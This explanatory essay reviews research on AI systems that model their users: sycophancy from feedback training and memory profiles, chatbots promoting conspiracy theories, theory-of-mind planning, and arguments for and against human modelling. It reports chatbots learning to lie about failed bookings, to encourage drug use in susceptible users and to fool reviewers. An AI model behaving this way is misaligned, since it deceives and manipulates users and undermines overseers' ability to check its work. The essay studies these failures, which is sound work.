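Training a model directly on its users' reactions can do much more damage. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed urges such as wanting to take drugs, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users approved of this, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

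The susceptible users were easy to find because each conversation included background on the user, which the researchers had designed to hint at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A real system might have to infer this from much weaker evidence, but a stored profile could supply this information.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

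Most users don't say what they want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model is trained without information about what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model before and after this training on Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Before this training, the model told 34% of these people that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the simulated users.

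Asking for honesty did not measurably protect people. The rate rose by 11 points among people who asked the model to say directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not ask. The model could distinguish people at fault from others as well as before, but it had become more willing to take anyone's side. In the quarrel example, an assistant that can't tell people apart stays honest, but Zhang and colleagues' model rarely challenged its users during training, so it had little chance to learn that honesty could be rewarded.

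Training the model with access to users' goals concentrated its flattery on people who asked for validation. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people at fault who had other goals.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of users they train on. Their evidence is fairly strong within their simulation, because the Qwen model stayed close to its original rate when none of the training users sought validation. Changing the reward from users' emotional reactions to a general rating of the conversation helped less, and most of the effect remained. A company that trains on real users can't choose what they want, so it would have to estimate the mix and adjust for it.

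It is also hard to protect susceptible users by identifying them in advance. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility depended on how a message was framed. Someone a system classed as resistant might therefore still give in to a different approach. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects persisted a week later.

### Profiles and agreement

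Giving an assistant a profile of the user can make it more sycophantic without further training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

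| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with a memory profile (points) | Change with the full conversations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |

These increases do not show that the models had worked out what each student wanted to hear. Jain and colleagues tested this on two models and found that more accurate guesses about a student's personality did not go with more agreement. Three models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student.

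Political mirroring did depend on how well the model could infer the person's politics. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe the student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could not infer them at all.

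Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a profile's content from the effect of having any profile. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a fictional user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and tested 14 models on them. Adding that user's profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while adding someone else's profile hardly changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. So a profile's content can matter, at least when the user's message closely fits it, as these were designed to.

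They suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. They did not test a system that decides when to do this, but the increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which remembered details influenced a reply and letting them reduce personalisation, but tested neither.

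### Memories that preserve a mistake

Memory can also distort factual answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who once said they had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. If the user later asks whether this is true, an assistant that retrieves the memory may say yes. In a preliminary test, adding such memories raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate from 24.3% to 52.3% and lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%.

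The memory may accurately record what the person believes, but the assistant goes wrong by treating that belief as evidence about the Great Wall. This is the reverse of the perspective leakage that Qian and colleagues described, because here the person's belief leaks into what the model treats as fact.

Part of the problem arises from what memory systems save. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view and the assistant responded. Memory systems tended to save the user's view without the assistant's correction. GPT-5.2 then answered moral questions that it had answered correctly without any context. It switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it saw only what Mem0, a commercial system, had saved. On science and medical questions, the figures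 were 1.1% and 3.5%.

Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0, and used a separate test to check that the assistant could still recall useful facts:

| What the assistant received | Switched to the user's view on moral questions | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mem0 memories | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Memories with a warning that they may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Memories drawn from both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 75.2% |
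| A short summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and were about as long as the memories they replaced. But the researchers had no way to update a summary when the user changed their mind, and they expect summaries to work less well as conversations accumulate. Their way of including the assistant's replies often recorded the assistant's corrections as if the user had said them. The switch rate with Mem0 was much lower, at 6.9%, in conversations where the user accepted a correction.

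Systems also retrieve memories they don't need. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned entries even for completely unrelated questions, and that models paid more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question. Scores for appropriate personalisation fell by 26% to 61% compared with the same models without memory.

Retrieving fewer memories reduces sycophancy but makes the memory less useful. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97%. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the study searched for cases that made models fail and counted one bad reply in three as a failure. Its comparison of fixes is more informative. Giving the model only the memories most similar to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to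 use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A better compromise was to instruct the model to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

Sycophancy may last longer in agents that update themselves. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether agents save users' claims in their own profiles and skills, where they can affect later work. Retraining or altering a model to reduce sycophancy has its own risks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that an intervention on models' internal mechanisms reduced sycophancy but also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

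### Promoting conspiracy theories

An AI can mislead people without a detailed model of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI either to promote the theory or to debunk it. The AI could respond to what people said, but the study did not test user modelling because it did not compare AIs that knew more or less about the participants.

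| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when told to promote (0–100 scale) | Change when told to debunk |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the experiment with safeguards removed, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the promoting AI, and by 0.37 among those who talked to the debunking one. The difference was small but statistically significant. (One sentence in the paper reverses the pooled ratings, contradicting its abstract and discussion.) A company that picked whichever version raised trust in AI more would have picked the one that misled people. People who already trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the AI argued.

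The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds without significantly weakening the debunking. With this instruction, the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and in those it often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction but still raised belief by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Checking each claim separately would miss this kind of deception.

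People who want to spread a conspiracy theory would not add such an instruction, so the model itself needs to resist. GPT-5.2 mostly did: it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people who had talked to the promoting AI believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came straight away, which would seldom happen outside an experiment.

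### Planning what someone will believe

A system can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. In the Sally and Ann story, someone who wants Sally to hold a false belief can send her out of the room before moving the marble. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can make such plans. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Sometimes the goal was to make one character believe something about another character's beliefs.

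Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks and 40 people on 15 of those tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than the people, although its results varied more with the story's setting. On tasks involving false beliefs, it did about as well at producing the beliefs as at answering questions about them. This is a better result for functional theory of mind than older models achieved in Riemer and colleagues' experiments.

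Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this encouraging for AI safety, but false beliefs are harder to produce because the planner usually has to hide something, so the result doesn't show that the models were reluctant to deceive. The characters also only watched and did as they were told, whereas real people ask questions and compare what they've heard.

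The same skill has honest uses. An assistant could show the latest flight information to someone waiting for a friend, so that they know the plane will be late. Slater and colleagues recommend testing agents' actions as well as their answers. Such tests can reveal what a system can do, but they won't stop it from deceiving people. A bonus for accurate beliefs, like the one in TICC-POMDP, could discourage deception, though Lee and colleagues tested theirs only on a shopping robot.

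Over longer periods, a system might also change what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that systems could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions. Asking users whether they are satisfied would not detect this, because the system would be satisfying preferences it had helped to create.

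### Privacy of inferred mental states

A record of what someone fears, doubts or intends can be as sensitive as a medical record, even if every entry is accurate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found psychological information in 52% of the 2,050 ChatGPT memories it examined. 28% contained personal data as defined in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. About a third of the 80 participants had health information saved, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless users asked. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

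An entry such as "has a fear of failure" may fall outside the specially protected categories, yet the person may not want an employer or insurer to read it. If designers build models of people at all, they could treat every inferred mental state as sensitive, which would affect how they handle consent, inspection and deletion.

A system would have to get consent before it makes an inference about someone, because people can't be expected to object to something they don't notice. In *Power of Words* (2025), a chatbot used conversational tactics to draw out private information, and users often took these tactics as signs that the system was capable and helpful. A general agreement to "personalisation" would therefore not be enough. A system should state what it would infer, such as mood or trust, and how it would use this. People should be able to refuse and still use the service.

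**Inspection** would have to cover the system's guesses about a person as well as saved facts. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data, and the participants used that right to obtain the memories they donated. But *FORGETMENOT* found that assistants' memory pages leave much out, and estimates in a model's activations stay hidden unless a dashboard like TalkTuner displays them. People would also need to see which remark led to each inference and how confident the system is in it, because it is hard to dispute a conclusion without knowing its basis.

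An inference is harder to delete than a fact. If a system deletes an entry saying that someone fears failure but keeps the conversation it came from, it can make the same inference again. To prevent this, the system would have to delete the conversation and any summaries of it too, or keep an instruction not to repeat the inference, which would reveal what it had inferred.

People can also keep sensitive details out of the record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool that warns users when a message might reveal something sensitive and suggests another wording. In its tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages prevented a system from linking the information to the user, while largely keeping their meaning. The tests used open models that imitated ChatGPT's memory only roughly, so the tool might work less well with ChatGPT itself.

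Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the system keep inferences only as long as they are useful. Maya's assistant needs to estimate whether she has read the email about the 9:40 train, but it can discard that estimate once the train has left.

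## Arguments against building models of people

Rules about consent and deletion make sense only if AI systems should infer people's mental states at all. Some AI safety researchers, philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that they should, for different reasons. The safety argument is the broadest because it covers everything a system learns about people.

### Keeping systems ignorant of people

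Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged safety researchers to look for ways to build very capable AI that does not depend on "human models". The term refers to what a system learns about people's preferences, approval and behaviour, including models of particular people and a general sense of which answers people like.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose an AI designs transit systems, and reviewers test it on made-up cities before using it on a real one. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good to the reviewers is probably good. If it also knows what reviewers look for, it may produce plans that look better than they are. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, which may raise the student's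 score but makes it a poorer guide to what the student knows.

Suppose half of the AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of approved plans are good. If the AI learns to get 80% of its bad plans approved, that figure falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% reviewers would get by approving every plan.

An AI that knows nothing about its reviewers can still end up fooling them. If they revise it until they find no more flaws, the flaws that remain may be ones they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden flaws weaker than the pressure in an AI that models its reviewers, because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a plan.

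Critics also argue that bugs do more harm in a system that models people. A programming error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving system would only make it bad at puzzles, but the same error in a system that models what people want would make it pursue what they most dislike. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training a language model on human ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so when an error reversed the reward, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

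The argument about manipulation applies most directly to models of individuals. A system that can predict people's mistakes can use those predictions to hide what it is doing or get around their security. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in design or programming could turn one into the other. A system that knows little about people would have to learn about them before it could manipulate them. If a system accurately represents people's values and cares about them, outsiders can also threaten it by threatening what those people value.

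Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only slightly to this risk.

They do not treat any of these arguments as decisive. It is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on knowledge of people, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

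### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who debated these arguments with Garrabrant in 2021, accepted much of the reasoning but not the conclusion. Shah's main reply is that useful systems need to know about people. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do, so 20 bits would narrow a million possibilities to about one. A system with enough of this information to be very useful already knows a lot about people, even if nobody designed a component to model them. Avoiding human models would therefore mean giving up the most useful systems. Shah thought developers would do that only if they coordinated worldwide or one of them was far ahead of the rest.

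Another reply is that human oversight teaches a system about people. Overseers can judge only a system's results, or they can also judge how it reached them. Results in physics contain little information about people, but judgements about good reasoning contain much more. Garrabrant raised this as a drawback of oversight. Shah, who had begun by arguing that the task mattered far more than the source of feedback, accepted the point but saw it as a reason against keeping systems ignorant of people. Developers who tried to do so would have to give up feedback on a system's reasoning, and that feedback could make the system much safer.

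Keeping an AI system ignorant of people may also protect them only for a while. Shah pointed out that a far more capable system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about people, and might do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could only be temporary.

By then Garrabrant thought the best argument for avoiding human models was that it makes AI easier to oversee, a point the 2019 essay had left out. If a system is supposed to think only about physics, an overseer who can inspect its internal workings can treat any thought about people as a warning. But if its job involves people, the overseer has to tell thoughts about helping them from thoughts about manipulating them, which is much harder. Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that human models would make it harder. Neither expected the plan of keeping AI ignorant of people to succeed. Garrabrant still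 wanted some researchers to pursue it, because its risks differ from those of the usual approach and few people were studying it.

### How far the safety argument still applies

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that developers could make AI less likely to model humans by training it in simulated environments instead of on human text and video. Developers of the leading systems chose human text, and language models now estimate a user's age or gender without being asked. It is too late to keep these systems from learning about people in general. Developers can still avoid teaching specialised systems about people. Examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing agents that learned to coordinate without human data.

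The argument about checking a system's work has become more urgent because experiments have shown chatbots learning to flatter users who reward flattery. Designers can still control how much a system knows about each person and which decisions use that knowledge. Maya's assistant could choose her train without access to any estimate of her trust, and use the estimate only to decide what to explain. Someone checking whether the train was a good choice would then not have to worry that the assistant picked it because she would accept it too easily.

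Garrabrant's point about oversight is harder to answer for a system that tries to calibrate trust. A robot arm that moves the bottles first to build trust it deserves makes much the same calculations as one that does so to build trust it doesn't deserve. An overseer who notices that the arm is modeling the person's trust would still have to compare the level of trust it aims for with its real success rate.

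### Whether machines can be trusted

For some philosophers, calibrating trust in a machine is a confused aim. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust:

- On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something.
- On the affective account, it means believing that they will do it out of goodwill towards you.
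- On the normative account, it means expecting it of them because they ought to do it, so that they deserve blame if they don't.

All three accounts of trust require confidence in the other party, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability to their actions. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. But AI feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so it fits only the rational account, which Ryan considers a form of reliance rather than trust.

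Ryan supports this distinction by pointing out that people are disappointed when a lift breaks down but feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan also cites the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on the employer's behaviour, but they would be wrong to trust the employer.

Lee and See's definition of trust is closest to the rational account because it doesn't depend on the machine's motives. Ryan would therefore call most of what engineers measure "reliance", a term that in Ryan's usage covers expectations as well as behaviour.

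If a system models people, they could be more tempted to believe, mistakenly, that it cares about them. On the affective account of trust, a trustworthy person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A system with a second-order model can represent that a person is counting on it and act differently as a result, which may look to that person like caring. This impression may be hard to resist. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs and intentions to systems that they acknowledge have none.

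Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied how such impressions relate to people's behaviour. They asked 410 people in the US which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT but really came from earlier participants, and let them change their answers. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often. People who thought it more conscious did not take it more often, although they reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general.

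On factual questions, believing that an AI has feelings seems to affect what people say about trust more than what they do. However, the study measured only correlations. Someone comparing populations also has little reason to care about an adviser's goodwill, so the belief might matter more to someone asking whether to leave their partner.

### The functional reply

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that goodwill is the wrong test for machines. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designers' intentions. Others come from what earlier machines of the same kind did well, which is why people still make them. Suppose a company designs a cancer detector that can't recognise simple tumours. It works as its designers intended, but it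 isn't trustworthy, because people keep making cancer detectors to find tumours.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, also question the argument from betrayal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. If he stops, you may be disappointed, but you can't complain of betrayal because he never owed you sandwiches. They suggest that betrayal depends on whether you were entitled to expect the sandwiches or merely predicted them. People are entitled to expect a cancer detector to find tumours, so in this sense a machine could betray them.

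This account is harder to defend for machines whose function conflicts with their users' interests. The critics J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup point to systems such as YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then count as trustworthy under this account. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. They think moral norms govern how people use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

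Their answer is consistent, and it shows that trust in a machine can make sense without goodwill. But it offers little protection to people whose assistant models them. An assistant whose function was to keep people talking could flatter them constantly and still be trustworthy in this functional sense. To decide whether to trust a particular assistant, people would also need to know what its function is and whose interests it serves.

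### What would change if Ryan is right

Much of the engineering would stay the same. The trust-POMDP would still estimate how likely a person thinks the arm is to succeed, and designers would only need to rename the variable.

On Ryan's view, a system could report how often it succeeds, but it should not say that it cares about the user or ask for their trust. Testers would also have to interpret a higher questionnaire score for a robot's sincerity or ethics as a sign that more people had misunderstood what the robot is, unless those people were rating the company behind it.

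Developers and users would also remain responsible when a system misuses its model of someone. Ryan rejects the argument that developers are less responsible when AI acts independently, and says it would be absurd for a car maker to deny responsibility for a crash caused by its software. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) similarly holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people. Kelp and Simion object that well-meaning people with reliable tools can still produce systematic injustice, so users would need evidence of results as well as good intentions.

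These changes would be worthwhile even if Simion and Kelp are right about trust, because a system's claim to care is not evidence that it works well.

### Understanding people through interaction

Enactivists, who understand thinking as active engagement with the world, question the psychology behind these designs. They hold that people mostly understand each other by interacting and seldom need to infer hidden mental states. Two people carrying a sofa through a doorway, for example, adjust to each other's pushes and pulls without working out what the other believes.

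Bohl and van den Bos (2012), in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, describe several criticisms of theory of mind. Critics say that it wrongly treats mental states as hidden, when people can often see directly that someone is angry or reaching for a cup. They also say that it treats people as spectators, as in false-belief tests, where a child watches a character but never interacts with her. Finally, they say that it locates understanding within individuals, when some of it arises through interaction. For example, someone who becomes afraid when another person gets angry learns something about the situation from their own fear. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013), in *Enactivism is not interactionism*, object that this summary misdescribes their position, so it may not fit every enactivist.

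If the critics are right, a system that infers beliefs from observed behaviour is based on a mistaken theory of how people understand each other. Partly because of such doubts, Wang and colleagues would rather have a product's existing functions keep adjusting to people's reactions than add a separate component for inferring mental states. They did not test whether this works better.

But a machine doesn't have to work as people do. CLIPS, for instance, used explicit calculation and inferred goals about as well as human observers did. An assistant that communicates only in text also lacks most of what enactivists say people use to understand each other, such as faces, movement and a shared place. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* argues that enactivism and theory of mind contradict each other, but it allows for some model-like theorising when embodied understanding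 is lacking. A text-based assistant nearly always lacks that understanding.

Bohl and van den Bos argue that interaction and inference complement each other. Interaction may be enough when people cooperate honestly and things go smoothly, but they doubt it is enough when there is conflict, competition or misunderstanding. Misplaced trust can be a misunderstanding that the interaction doesn't reveal. For example, a person who wrongly trusts an unreliable robot arm sits still, so nothing seems wrong until a glass breaks.

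### Asking and repairing instead of guessing

A system can also avoid much of the guesswork by asking people, telling them what they might have missed, and correcting misunderstandings as they come up. Maya's assistant could reply, "Your train now leaves at 9:40. Do you still want a reminder at 8:30?" She can read this in a few seconds. It works whether she missed the email or just likes to be early, so the assistant doesn't need to estimate what she believes.

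If the assistant had only asked Maya whether she was sure about 8:30, she would have said yes, because people can't report a mistake they don't know they are making. For the same reason, an unreliable arm should tell the person how often it drops glasses rather than ask whether it may take one.

Telling people everything stops working when there is too much to tell. An assistant that mentioned every change to every booking would soon teach people to skip its messages. In Okamura and Yamada's study, drone operators responded to a well-timed written warning but not to an indicator that was always visible. Some estimate of what a person knows or expects can help a system choose what to mention and when. The enactivist objection is therefore a good reason to test any such system against a simpler one that asks and informs, but it doesn't justify ruling out inference in advance.

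### Objections to every model and objections to particular uses

Objections to flattery and commercial steering are objections to particular uses of a model of a person. They don't apply if the model is accurate, the person has agreed to it, and the system uses it only to help them reach their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies even then, because the model would still make the system harder for reviewers to check, and a bug could still cause the system to use the model against the person.

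Ryan's objection depends on how a system appears to people, not on whether it models them. A robot arm can plan around someone's expectations without seeming to care about that person, while a chatbot may seem caring even if it has no model of its user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a human name or a friendly voice may lead people to give a system more credibility than its abilities justify.

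Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether to model people, and then either doing it very well or not doing it at all. Shah preferred to treat human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. The scale is more realistic for assistants trained on human text, because they can't avoid modelling people to some degree. Designers can still ask whether the benefit of each further piece of knowledge about a person justifies making the system harder to check.

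Companies can also respond to a rule against one use by withdrawing a whole product. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports that China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services prohibit engineering emotional dependence. Major platforms responded by removing their companion features, and millions of users lost the interactions they had built up, whether or not they had become dependent.
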